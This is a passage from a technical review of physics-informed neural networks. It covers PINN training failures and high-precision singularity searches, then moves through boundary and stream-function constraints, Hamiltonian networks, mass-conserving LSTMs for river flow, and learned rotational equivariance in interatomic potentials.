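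Limited precision is a separate cause. Xu and colleagues resumed a run in double precision, and both the loss and the error fell. Further training of an overfitting network would have lowered only the loss, so on their dense grid the optimiser had stopped too soon. They describe failure as a loss near zero with a large error, but their single-precision losses of 0.20 on the reaction equation and 0.47 on Allen–Cahn are far from zero. Andersen and Matsubara found the same kind of stall on Allen–Cahn, where the training and test losses stalled together in single precision and double precision fixed it. They don't call this a "failure mode", which makes the claim in their title easier to defend.

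Only one of the four accounts looks wrong, at least for convection: the idea that training gets permanently stuck. The success of the curriculum shows that the loss is still hard to minimise.

Computing the loss at fresh random points distinguishes the two main causes of PINN failure. If this loss is far above the training loss, the remedies are more points, moving points or a slope penalty. If both losses are high, the remedies are higher numerical precision, a better estimate of curvature or an easier problem to start from. If both are low, the network nearly satisfies the equation, though a later section shows that the loss at fresh points is a poor way to rank finished models.

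### Residuals close to rounding error

The most precise PINNs so far come from a search for *singularities* in fluid equations, where an initially smooth solution develops infinite gradients in a finite time. An unstable singularity forms only from perfectly tuned initial conditions. A simulation that steps forward in time will drift away from it because of rounding errors.

Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, avoided stepping through time. They looked for solutions that keep their shape while shrinking towards a point:

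φ(x, t) = (1 − t)^k Φ(y), with y = x/(1 − t)^(1+λ).

Here λ is an unknown number that sets how fast the solution shrinks (it is not a loss weight), k depends on λ, and the singularity forms at t = 1. Substituting this form into the fluid equation removes time and leaves an equation for the fixed shape Φ, which the PINN represents. Finding λ is an inverse problem without measurements, but it can have an answer because smooth shapes seem to exist only for isolated values of λ.

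The search covered three systems. The Córdoba-Córdoba-Fontelos (CCF) equation is a one-dimensional model of fluid motion, the porous-media equations describe flow through material such as soil, and the Boussinesq equations are closely related to the Euler equations for frictionless flow near a wall. Wang and colleagues report the largest residual on a dense grid, a stricter measure than the average at the training points:

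| System | Solutions found | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| CCF | stable and first unstable | about 10⁻¹³ |
| CCF | second unstable | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Porous media | stable and three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Boussinesq | stable and three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

Only the residuals of 10⁻¹³ are at the limit of double precision. The others are still far below the roughly 10⁻³ that an earlier PINN reached on the Boussinesq equations.

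The team ran into the usual training problems. Without further conditions, the network would have returned zero everywhere, so they fixed the solution's value at a chosen point. Training on the residual alone could give "spiky" solutions that were accurate only near the collocation points, so they also penalised the residual's first and second derivatives. To leave the network less to learn, they mapped the infinite domain onto a finite one and multiplied the network's output by factors that gave it the right symmetry and the right decay at large distances.

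The optimiser mattered just as much. Adam and L-BFGS were not accurate enough, so the networks were trained with the Gauss–Newton method, which treats every residual as a linear function of the weights and solves the resulting least-squares problem at each step. In the u′ = −2u example, the residual is linear in a and b, so one step would find the minimum. A network needs many steps, and each involves a matrix with as many rows and columns as there are weights. This was feasible because the networks had at most tens of thousands of weights. For one CCF solution, the method reduced the largest residual to about 10⁻⁸ in roughly three hours on one graphics processor.

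They then froze the first network and trained a second one to correct its error. A small error obeys an almost linear equation, which is easier to solve. The error also varies quickly, so they gave the second network sines and cosines at the main frequency of the remaining residual. On the CCF equation, this lowered the largest residual by another five orders of magnitude.

Some of the same researchers later reached the steepest solutions. In *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks*, Wang, Léger and colleagues (2025) found that steep regions dominated the loss and obscured the weak signal near the origin that determines λ. Weighting the steep regions about ten times less helped, while giving them more points or more weight did not and could make the solution worse. They then divided the residual by a measure of the solution's local steepness.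 Combined with second-stage training, this brought all the known CCF solutions to about 10⁻¹³ and revealed a fourth unstable solution of the porous-media equations.

This seems to contradict R3, which concentrates points where the residual is high, but high residuals have different causes in the two cases. In the failed convection runs, the residual is high where the network has departed from the true solution, whereas in the singularity problems it is high where the true solution is steep, because even a small relative error there leaves a large residual.

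The follow-up also compared repeated runs. With the ordinary loss and the same λ, networks that started from different random weights all reached residuals of about 10⁻⁶, but their solutions differed by about 10⁻⁴ on average and by 10⁻³ in the steep region. After the reweighting, the differences were about 10⁻⁸, the same size as the residual. Repeating a run requires little more than computer time, and in this case it revealed an error a hundred times larger than the residual.

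Much of this success depends on adapting the method to one equation at a time. Wang and colleagues say they are not offering PINNs as general-purpose solvers, and they make no claims about speed, which a later section covers. A different team, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), also tailored its method in *High precision PINNs in unbounded domains*. It worked on the form of the solution, the sampling and the optimiser, and lowered the loss on the Boussinesq equations by four orders of magnitude compared with an earlier PINN.

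Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*, have since found a candidate singularity for the Euler equations in unbounded space, which the 2025 search had left as a key challenge. Training worked when they let the singularity travel along its axis. A stationary version is mathematically equivalent, but training consistently failed when they imposed the mirror symmetry that often goes with it.

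Their results also show how much the optimiser matters. Adam stalled at a mean squared residual of about 10⁻⁴, while two methods that use curvature reached 10⁻⁶ and then 10⁻¹⁰. The last figure is a mean square, so it corresponds to a typical residual of 10⁻⁵. After converting the network to piecewise polynomials, they could guarantee only that the residual never exceeded about 10⁻³.

A small residual does not prove that an exact solution exists nearby. The proof also needs an argument that the errors stay under control, and the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in September that this candidate still lacked one. In November, Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had used another method, with heavy use of AI, to prove that the Euler equations can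 form a singularity without a boundary or an outside force. Buckmaster had also worked on the PINN search. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an AI-generated proof that singularities can form in fluids with viscosity. According to Ganeshram and colleagues, these results came almost entirely from language models that built on existing mathematics.

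## Building the law into the architecture

To make a law a hard constraint instead of a penalty in the loss, modelers usually let an ordinary network output an unrestricted intermediate quantity, then apply a fixed formula that turns any such quantity into a result that obeys the law. The proof that the result obeys the law depends only on the formula, so it holds for any weights. Rotational symmetry can be built in the same way, and the next section covers when that is worthwhile.

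### Boundary values

Consider a metal rod of length 1 whose ends stay at temperatures a and b. Write the temperature along it as

u_w(x) = a + (b − a)x + x(1 − x) N_w(x),

where N_w is the network. The factor x(1 − x) is zero at both ends, so the output there is a and b for any value of N_w. The general recipe is u_w = g + D N_w, where g is any smooth function with the right boundary values and D is zero on the boundary and nowhere else. For a disc of radius 1, D = 1 − x² − y² will do.

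A careless choice of D can rule out the true solution. Suppose both ends are at zero and even heating gives u″ = −1, so the solution is x(1 − x)/2. With D = x(1 − x), the network only has to learn the constant ½. If D were x²(1 − x)² instead, the end temperatures would still be exact, but the slope at x = 0, which should be ½, would be zero for any weights.

For the convection equation on a loop, one can write

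u_w(x, t) = sin x + t N_w(sin x, cos x, t).

At t = 0 this is sin x, and it has the same value at x = 0 and x = 2π because the sine and cosine do. The loss now contains only the residual, so there are no weights λ to balance. The network can still fail as before, with an output that starts as sin x and drops to almost nothing before the first collocation time. A later section compares the residuals that hard and soft constraints leave in practice.

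### Incompressible flow

For a flow in two dimensions, let the network output a single number ψ at each point, the *stream function*, and define the velocity as

u = ∂ψ/∂y, v = −∂ψ/∂x.

The divergence is then

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = ∂²ψ/∂x∂y − ∂²ψ/∂y∂x = 0,

because the order of differentiation makes no difference for a smooth function. In three dimensions, the curl of a vector field has the same property.

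The blood-flow example showed that conserving mass does not determine the flow rate. One can build that in as well if it is known. For a channel with walls at y = 0 and y = 1 that carries a volume Q per second, take

ψ_w = Q(3y² − 2y³) + y²(1 − y)² N_w(x, y).

The flow through any cross-section is the difference in ψ_w between the walls, which is Q. Both velocity components are zero at the walls, as they should be for a viscous fluid. The factor y²(1 − y)² is right here because the slope of ψ at the wall is the fluid's velocity there, although the same kind of factor ruined the solution for the rod.

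With N_w = 0 the formula gives u = 6Qy(1 − y), the exact steady flow between parallel plates. Any other N_w also gives a flow that conserves mass, has flow rate Q and has zero velocity at the walls, but that flow may contain eddies that no force sustains. The formula doesn't enforce Newton's second law, so the model still has to learn it from data or from a residual in the loss.

### Energy

Hamiltonian mechanics describes a system by its positions q, its momenta p and its energy H(q, p), the *Hamiltonian*. The motion follows from

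dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

For the pendulum, q is the angle, p is mℓ² dθ/dt and H = p²/(2mℓ²) + mgℓ(1 − cos q). The first equation restates the definition of p and the second is the equation of motion.

In a *Hamiltonian neural network*, which Greydanus and colleagues introduced in 2019, the network outputs one number, H_w(q, p), and automatic differentiation turns it into rates of change. By the chain rule,

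dH_w/dt = (∂H_w/∂q)(∂H_w/∂p) − (∂H_w/∂p)(∂H_w/∂q) = 0.

Training reduces the average of (∂H_w/∂p − dq/dt)² + (∂H_w/∂q + dp/dt)², where the rates dq/dt and dp/dt come from data. *Learning Hamiltonian Dynamics at Scale* (2025) gives this loss with a sign error in the second term, corrected here, and describes two main versions of the method. One uses a single network for the whole energy, and the other uses separate networks for kinetic and potential energy.

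The two products cancel exactly only if time is continuous. A solver takes finite steps, and the simplest one (Euler's method) multiplies the energy of a mass on a spring by 1 + h² at every step of size h. With h = 0.1 and a period of 2π, the energy grows by 87% in one period. Solvers designed for Hamiltonian systems avoid this growth. But the standard guarantee for the popular velocity Verlet solver assumes that the energy is a function of p plus a function of q, as *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe, 2026) points out. A single network for H_w need not have that form.

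### Exact conservation at the wrong frequency

Take a mass on a spring, in units where the true energy is H = p²/2 + q²/2, and suppose that training ends with

H_w = p²/2 + 1.21q²/2.

The true motion obeys d²q/dt² = −q. Released from rest at q = 1, the mass follows q = cos t. The learned motion obeys d²q/dt² = −1.21q, so it follows q = cos 1.1t, with a frequency of 1.1 instead of 1. After five true periods, at t = 10π, the real mass is back at q = 1. The predicted mass has completed five and a half cycles and is at q = −1, the largest possible error, even though H_w has stayed at exactly 0.605 throughout.

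Checking the true energy would not reveal much either. Along the predicted path, the energy oscillates between 0.5 and 0.605 without drifting, and at t = 10π it is 0.5, the correct value. With H_w = 1.1H, the network would conserve the true energy exactly and still predict a frequency of 1.1.

The constraint does rule out some worse errors. In the example, the learned force is wrong by 0.21q. Suppose an unconstrained network instead gets it wrong by 0.21p, so that dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q + 0.21p. The error is of similar size, but it pushes the mass in the direction it is already moving, and after five periods the swing is about 27 times too wide. A Hamiltonian network cannot make this mistake, because its ∂(dq/dt)/∂q and ∂(dp/dt)/∂p are the same mixed derivative of H_w with opposite signs, so they must add up to zero. In the unconstrained network they add up to 0.21.

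### Taking Hamiltonian networks apart

Early Hamiltonian networks predicted motion much better than unconstrained ones, and the usual explanation was that they conserve energy. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation by adding the ingredients of a Hamiltonian network one at a time to a *neural ODE*, a network that outputs rates of change directly. The test systems were pendulums linked in chains by rods or springs, and the test runs were 20 times as long as the training runs.

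They first added a penalty that pushed the neural ODE towards Hamiltonian structure, but the benefit was negligible even at the best weight. Next they fixed dq/dt to be the velocity, so the network had to learn only the acceleration. This "second-order structure" is part of any Hamiltonian network with a separate kinetic-energy term, and it accounted for most of the advantage. For example, it would rule out the error H_w = 1.1H, but not the error of 1.21 in the spring's stiffness.

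A gap remained for the chains with rigid rods. Modellers describe these by their angles, which makes the formula for the energy much shorter than the formulas for the accelerations, and so easier to learn. For the spring chains, described in x and y coordinates, the energy and acceleration formulas are about equally complicated, and the gap disappeared.

*Separable Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2023) supports part of this account. It compares a plain Hamiltonian network with seven versions that encourage or force the energy to split into kinetic and potential parts. When the architecture already enforced the split, a penalty for violating it was redundant and only added computing time.

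Gruver and colleagues found that Hamiltonian networks and neural ODEs with equally accurate trajectories violated conservation of the true energy about equally, and that the violation grew steadily with time for both. They argue that nothing keeps the learned energy H_w close to the true energy H, because training compares only their slopes and small errors in slope can add up.

That argument goes too far. Suppose the slopes of H_w and H differ by at most δ everywhere. H_w is constant along the predicted path, so the true energy H changes only as much as the difference H_w − H does. That change is at most δ times the straight-line distance between the starting and ending states, however long the motion took. If the motion stays in a bounded region, the energy error is bounded for all time. The bound that Gruver and colleagues derive for an unconstrained network instead grows in proportion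 to time. The steady growth they measured is compatible with a bounded error, since a complicated system can take a long time to reach the limit.

Kemunto and colleagues found a bounded error when they compared a Hamiltonian network with a standard one on a single pendulum, over five training runs and with the same solver for both. After about 16 periods, the Hamiltonian network's energy drift was 42 times smaller. Its mean squared trajectory error was 15.8 times smaller, which is about four times smaller in distance. They did not require the energy to split into two parts, so second-order structure cannot explain the gain.

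However, a single pendulum is the most favourable case for energy conservation, because its state is a point in a plane and keeping H_w constant confines it to one curve. The state of a chain of five pendulums has ten coordinates, so under the same constraint it can still move in nine dimensions.

Recent work aims to learn the energy function more accurately. In *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition*, Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026) note that a network for H_w has the same spectral bias as other networks and smooths over fine detail. They replace the single large energy function with a sum of smaller functions, one for each kind of interaction between parts of the system. This gave more accurate forces and long-run predictions than other networks with built-in structure, including at energies outside the training data.

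Building in Hamiltonian structure can also make a model's predictions worse. A plain Hamiltonian network conserves energy, so it cannot represent motion with friction. One remedy is to add a learned term for friction and outside forces. On pendulums with drag, Gruver and colleagues matched the performance of such a network with a neural ODE that had second-order structure and far fewer parameters. On simulated walking robots, whose feet hit the ground and whose motors add energy, Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every system tested.

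### A network with a water balance

A river basin is an open system too, but one can still track the water that enters and leaves it. The standard learned model of river flow is the *long short-term memory network*, or LSTM. It processes weather data one day at a time and carries a list of numbers, its memory cells, from each day to the next. Its *gates* are numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the inputs and the network's state, that scale what enters, stays in and leaves each cell. The cells of an ordinary LSTM have no physical units, and the network can predict more water in the river than ever fell as rain.

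Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, turned the cells into water stores. Let c be the list of amounts stored yesterday and x today's rain or snow. The mass-conserving LSTM computes

m = R c + i x
c_new = (1 − o) ⊙ m
h = o ⊙ m,

where ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. The entries of i are the shares of the rain that go to each cell, and they add up to 1. The matrix R moves water between cells, and each of its columns adds up to 1, so it neither creates nor destroys any. The gate o sets the fraction of each cell that flows out today as h.

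Suppose two cells hold 6 and 4 mm of water, and 5 mm of rain falls, 80% of it into the first cell. If R moves a tenth of the first cell's old water to the second, the cells hold 5.4 + 4 = 9.4 mm and 4 + 0.6 + 1 = 5.6 mm, or 15 mm in all. If half of the first cell's water and a tenth of the second's then flow out, 5.26 mm leaves and 9.74 mm stays, which still adds up to 15 mm.

This works for any weights because the network passes its raw numbers through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Summing over the cells gives Σm = Σc + x and Σc_new + Σh = Σm, so the storage always equals the initial storage plus all the rain minus all the outflow so far.

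Some rain never reaches the river, however, because it evaporates or sinks into deep groundwater, and few basins have measurements of either. Nearing, Kratzert and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Learning Architecture for Conservative Dynamical Systems*, therefore exclude some of the model's outflow from the predicted streamflow. *Fast-Slow Streamflow Model Using Mass-Conserving LSTM* (2021) describes the usual version, which predicts streamflow by adding up the outflow from every cell but one. The remaining "trash cell" receives the unobserved losses.

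The outlet weakens the guarantee considerably, leaving only the constraint that the river cannot carry more water than has entered the basin. If 100 mm of rain falls on an empty basin, the model may send any amount from 0 to 100 mm down the river, possibly on the wrong day, and assign the rest to storage or losses.

### Does conserving water improve the forecast?

Hoedt and colleagues compared the two networks on 447 US basins using Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average flow. The median was 0.744 for the mass-conserving LSTM, 0.763 for the ordinary LSTM and 0.676 for the best traditional model. The mass-conserving LSTM was slightly better at the highest flows, underestimating the top 2% by 14.7%, compared with 15.7% for the ordinary one.

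That small advantage may not extend to the rarest floods. In *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (2022), Frame, Kratzert and colleagues found that adding the mass constraint reduced accuracy during extreme events.

Hoedt and colleagues also broke mass conservation in each part of their network in turn, and accuracy fell each time. They conclude that all the parts are necessary. But they used only five basins, and the test shows only that this design works best intact. The ordinary LSTM, which does not conserve mass, still had the higher median score.

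The network did better on a problem where all of the conserved quantity was accounted for. On pendulums with friction, where the conserved "mass" was energy, its mean squared error was 0.01, compared with 0.07 for an ordinary LSTM.

An ordinary LSTM can also learn an approximate water balance from data. *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) reports that an unconstrained LSTM balanced runoff and river flow over nine years about as well as a physical model did.

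### When a correct law meets incorrect data

Water is conserved in every real basin, but rainfall records can be wrong. Suppose 1,000 mm falls on a mountain basin in a year, 150 mm evaporates and 850 mm runs off. If the gauges miss snow on the ridges and record only 800 mm, a mass-conserving network cannot match the river's flow in the long run, even with zero evaporation. An ordinary LSTM can learn to predict more flow than the recorded rain would allow.

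The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that such errors might explain why LSTMs outperform traditional models, all of which conserve mass. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues tested this in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (2023), using 530 US basins and two rainfall records, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals differ. Daymet probably overestimates rain in the east. With Daymet, the median efficiency was 0.77 for the ordinary LSTM, 0.76 for the mass-conserving one and 0.65 for a traditional model. With NLDAS, they were 0.74, 0.74 and 0.67.

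Frame and colleagues conclude that conservation harms predictions but accounts for only a small part of the gap. On these figures it accounts for less than a tenth. However, they also measured how much information the predictions carry about the observed flow, pooled over all basins. With Daymet the scores were 0.40, 0.37 and 0.33. By this measure, about two-fifths of the gap is due to the constraint or to how this network implements it. Conservation also did not harm predictions in every case. With NLDAS, the mass-conserving network scored higher than the ordinary one in 282 basins and lower in 249 on the Kling–Gupta efficiency, another common score.

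The mass-conserving network may have handled Daymet because its outlet can discard recorded rain that never fell, but it has no way to supply rain that the gauges missed or groundwater from a neighbouring basin. *A Mass Conservation Relaxed (MCR) LSTM Model for Streamflow Simulation Across CONUS* (2025) therefore adds a gate that can add water as well as remove it. Across 531 basins, the relaxed network outperformed the strict one but not the ordinary LSTM. In the western US, the gain came mainly from adding water.

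Another option is to make the outlet more realistic. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, tied the losses to potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that would evaporate and pass through plants if water were unlimited. They raised the temperatures in the weather records of 212 basins around the Great Lakes by 4°C and left the rain unchanged. With a realistic estimate of the extra evaporation, traditional models predicted a median fall in river flow of 6 to 9%, and the ordinary LSTM predicted 20%. With a cruder estimate that exaggerates evaporation, the traditional models predicted falls of 17 to 25%.

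The plain mass-conserving network responded similarly to both estimates, although they imply very different losses. Only the version with the tied outlet showed a difference similar to the one in the traditional models. Conserving mass was therefore not enough to make the losses follow evaporation. But there are no observations of the warmer climate, so the test measures agreement with traditional models, which were less accurate on past flows.

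### Winter snow in the wrong account

Work on a snow-fed river shows where the water can go wrong inside such a network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, worked on a mountain watershed in Colorado where much of the year's water falls as snow and reaches the river in May and June. They trained three LSTMs on this watershed alone and again on 532 watersheds together, then tested them on ten later years:

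| Network | Efficiency, one watershed | Error in total flow | Efficiency, 532 watersheds | Error in total flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.73 | −8% | 0.76 | +30% |
| Mass-conserving | 0.68 | −6% | 0.80 | +17% |
| Relaxed | 0.57 | −4% | 0.85 | +10% |

The ranking reverses. After training on many watersheds, the ordinary LSTM's predictions had the highest correlation with the observed flow (0.95), but it greatly overestimated the total flow, and the constrained networks had smaller errors in the total. This is one watershed, so it does not overturn the national comparisons. Input length may also matter. In the local runs, the ordinary LSTM received 180 days of weather and the other two received 60, whereas in the joint runs all three received 365.

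Wang and colleagues also built a version that divides the watershed into a grid and keeps a water balance in every cell. The strict form reached an efficiency of 0.76 and the relaxed form 0.81, compared with 0.78 for a traditional grid model. They then compared the flow into the trash outlet with independent estimates of snow and evaporation. The flow peaked around February and was close to zero in summer, when evaporation should be highest, so the network was discarding the winter's snow rather than representing evaporation. This left the strict form with too little water when the snow melted, and it underestimated the river's flow. The relaxed form made up part of the shortage by adding water in May and June.

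Hoedt and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result from another basin, where the sum of four memory cells closely followed a snow model's estimate of the snowpack. The difference may come from how Wang and colleagues trained their network. Each training example started with empty stores, and the strict form received 60 days of weather. Its prediction for 15 June could therefore use only water that fell after mid-April, and not the winter's snow, whatever its weights were. Training also did not favour storing snow in February, because the loss counted only the flow on the last day of each example, and the river is low that day whether the network stores the snow or discards it.

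Wang and colleagues say short inputs may contribute, but note that the relaxed form had 180 days of input and still did not develop a clear snow store. A snow store was also less necessary in that form, because its extra gate could supply the missing water. They propose carrying the stores over from one example to the next and adding an explicit model of how snow builds up and melts.

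## Deciding whether to build a property in or let the model learn it

Faulty rainfall records can cause errors in a river model that conserves water exactly. Models of atoms mostly avoid this problem because they train on calculations that obey the relevant laws almost perfectly. This makes them useful for comparing properties guaranteed by the architecture with properties learned from examples. The two best-studied cases are rotational symmetry and conservation of energy.

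An *interatomic potential* is a function that takes the positions and chemical elements of a group of atoms and returns their potential energy E. The force on atom i is the downhill slope of that energy,

F_i = −∂E/∂x_i,

and a molecular dynamics simulation uses the forces to move the atoms in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Quantum-mechanical calculations can supply the energy and forces, but they are too slow for long simulations of many atoms. Researchers therefore train a network on a large collection of such calculations and run the simulation with the network.

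If you rotate a molecule in empty space, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. The energy should therefore be invariant under rotation, and the forces equivariant. An ordinary network that reads raw coordinates has neither property, because rotating the molecule changes the numbers it receives.

### How a layer can respect rotations

A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W is equivariant if

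W ρ_in(g) = ρ_out(g) W for every rotation g,

where ρ_in(g) and ρ_out(g) are the matrices that rotate the layer's input and output. This is the condition as stated by Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*. Suppose the input and output are both ordinary vectors in space, so that W has nine entries. Half turns about the three axes force the six off-diagonal entries to be zero, and quarter turns force the three diagonal entries to be equal. W can then only stretch or shrink the vector, and nine weights have become one. A layer with many input vectors can still mix them, but it has to treat the x, y and z components alike.

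The activation function can break the symmetry too. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, give the example of ReLU, a common choice that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged, but a half turn makes that vector (−1, −1), which ReLU changes to (0, 0). Equivariant networks instead multiply each vector by a number computed from lengths and angles, which do not change under rotation.

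A simple equivariant model of the force on atom i is

F_i = Σ_j φ(r_ij) (x_j − x_i),

where r_ij is the distance to atom j and φ is any network. Using relative positions takes care of shifts, and the sum takes care of the order in which one lists the atoms. Real architectures such as MACE and NequIP also carry quantities of higher *angular order*. A plain number has order 0 and a vector has order 1, while higher orders describe finer variation with direction. The products between these quantities are expensive to compute, which is one reason to look for an alternative.

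The alternative is *augmentation*. Each time a structure is used in training, the software applies the same random rotation to the structure and its target forces, and leaves the target energy unchanged. The network can take any form, but it has to learn from the examples that orientation does not matter.

### Measuring how well a model has learned a symmetry

The simplest measure of equivariance error is ‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖², the squared difference between the output for a rotated input and the rotated output. It depends on the rotation chosen. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, average over all rotations:

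A² = ⟨‖f(gx)‖²⟩ − ‖⟨g⁻¹ f(gx)⟩‖².

Here ⟨ ⟩ is the average over g, and g⁻¹ turns each output back to the original orientation. A is the standard deviation of the turned-back outputs, which is zero for an equivariant model because those outputs are all the same.

If f is ReLU, x = (1, 1), and we use only the four quarter turns, the inputs are (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the outputs are (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0). Turning the outputs back gives (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). The average squared length of these vectors is 1, and their average is (½, ½), which has squared length ½. So A = √½ ≈ 0.71, which is half the length of the input vector.

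The average (½, ½) is half the input, as it is for any other starting vector. As with mirror images, averaging makes the symmetry exact but requires running the model once per rotation. Rotations in space form a continuous set, so averaging over a few of them usually reduces the error without removing it.

A low A does not mean that a model is good. A network that always outputs zero has A = 0.

Hidden layers are harder to test because nobody knows in advance how their activations should change. For instance, when an image is rotated by 180 degrees, a filter that detects vertical edges flips the sign of its output, and a test that doesn't account for the flip would report a large error. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, instead check whether the activations for the original and rotated inputs determine each other. For large networks, they use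 a test that needs less computation, which compares the pattern of similarities between examples before and after rotation. If the rotation should preserve distances between activations, a score below the maximum rules out equivariance, though a maximum score does not prove it. Data augmentation usually raised the scores.

### How much data a symmetry replaces

Suppose the right answer stays the same under n rotations. A network with that symmetry built in treats n rotated copies of an example as one, and theory predicts it needs about 1/n as many examples as a network without it. However, the theorems cover simpler models than the usual neural networks.

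Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested the prediction on an artificial task. The inputs are points in a flat ring divided into 2n sectors with alternating labels, so rotating the ring by 1/n of a circle leaves the labels unchanged. The symmetric model runs a small network on all n rotated copies of a point and averages the outputs. Adly repeatedly doubled the training set size from 50 to 6,400 and recorded the smallest size at which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy.

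With n = 12, the symmetric model needed 400 examples and the plain network 6,400. The ratio of 16 is close to the predicted 12, given that the number of examples was increased by doubling, so the ratio could only be a power of two. Over seven values of n, Adly fitted a slope of 1.28 to the log of this ratio against the log of n, where theory predicts 1.

The slope is very uncertain. A 95% interval that allows for variation between training runs goes from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with more finely spaced training sizes gave a slope of −0.82. In a replication with new random seeds, the symmetric model needed 1,600 examples at n = 12 instead of 400. The experiment supports a large saving in this task but gives little evidence of how the saving grows with n.

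In one control, a penalty on large weights, set to restrict the network about as much as the symmetry does, brought no benefit, so the gain does not come from having a simpler model. In another, averaging over copies at the wrong angles did clearly worse than averaging over the same number at the right ones, and the interval for that difference excludes zero. The interval for the difference between the wrong symmetry and the plain network includes zero, so the results do not establish Adly's conclusion that a wrong symmetry is worse than none.

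In a further control, Adly trained an augmented network using a loss on its average output over all the rotated copies. This made it equivalent to the symmetric model during training, and the loss did not require the output for any single copy to be right. As a result, the network never reached 80% in the main experiment when n was 3 or more, but it matched the symmetric model exactly when Adly also averaged its outputs over the copies at test time. These results do not show that ordinary augmentation fails, because ordinary augmentation computes the loss on each copy separately, and the experiment did not include it.

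Built-in symmetry also helps with orientations that are missing from the training data. If a model and the system it describes are both equivariant, its error for a rotated case is

‖f(gx) − gy‖ = ‖g f(x) − gy‖ = ‖f(x) − y‖,

because rotation preserves lengths. Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, trained networks to predict how a scene changes, using a limited range of orientations. For the equivariant networks, the error was the same at every other orientation. For larger plain networks without augmentation, it rose about 13-fold in two dimensions and 17-fold in three. Augmentation over all rotations brought the ratio down to between 1.06 and 1.46.

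An equivariant network's error can be the same in every orientation without being small. In three dimensions, the equivariant network's squared error was 43% of the squared error from predicting no change. The larger plain networks did at least as well on the orientations used in training.

### How an unconstrained network acquires the symmetry

Domina and colleagues studied the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), a potential with no built-in rotational symmetry. A *transformer* is a network in which each element, here an atom or a link between two atoms, gathers information from the others according to *attention* weights that the network computes. They trained PET on a varied set of materials and molecules, which they rotated at random. The median ratio of equivariance error to total error was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress.

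Even when A is 31% of the typical force error, making the forces perfectly equivariant would reduce that error by only about 5%. Averaged over all orientations, the squared error is A² plus the squared error of the orientation-averaged prediction, so removing A would leave √(1 − 0.31²) ≈ 0.95 of the original error.

To follow the symmetry through the network, they split each layer's output into parts of different angular order, much as one splits a sound into frequencies:

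- PET starts from distances and relative positions, so its inputs contain only orders 0 and 1.
- The next layer is nonlinear and produces higher orders.
- Attention combines several neighbours. This creates quantities that change sign in a mirror, which the network cannot form from one neighbour at a time.
- Adding up the results suppresses most of the higher orders again.
- The final linear layer filters out most of what the target does not need.

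The model also learns the symmetry in stages. For about the first 20 passes through the data, every output behaved mainly like a plain number, even the forces. Then the vector part of the forces became dominant quite suddenly. The order-2 part of the stress appeared only after about 200 passes.

This suggests that PET should have difficulty learning targets unlike its starting features. Domina and colleagues trained it to predict a quantity computed from triple products of bond vectors, which changes sign under reflection. The error barely changed for about 120 passes and then dropped. On the order-8 part of a molecule's electron density, PET learned nothing in 2,000 passes and ended up predicting zeros. Its equivariance error fell throughout, as it must when a model's outputs approach zero. Adding input features up to order 4 or 8 solved the problem, though order 2 was not enough. The network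 no longer had to construct the high orders itself, although the added features contain no new information about the atoms.

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) look for the mechanism in a small standard transformer that classifies shapes made of points. Before normalisation, the attention score between points x_i and x_j is proportional to

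x_iᵀ B x_j,

where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity, this is the dot product of the two positions, which a rotation about the origin does not change. B does not have to be exactly that, because attention depends only on differences between scores. After training with 16 rotated copies per shape, the attention patterns on new shapes hardly changed under rotation. The team also trained cut-down networks that contained only the relevant parts and found that they could become invariant.

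Transformers learn some symmetries more easily than others. They needed few augmented copies to learn shifts, rotations and changes of scale, more to learn combinations of these, and had the most difficulty with transformations that distort angles. The invariance to shifts, rotations and scaling extended to larger transformations than any in training. PET works with relative positions, so it does not have to learn invariance to shifts. "Unconstrained" models of atoms usually have some symmetries built in and learn only rotations and reflections from training.

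### Constrained networks can be harder to train

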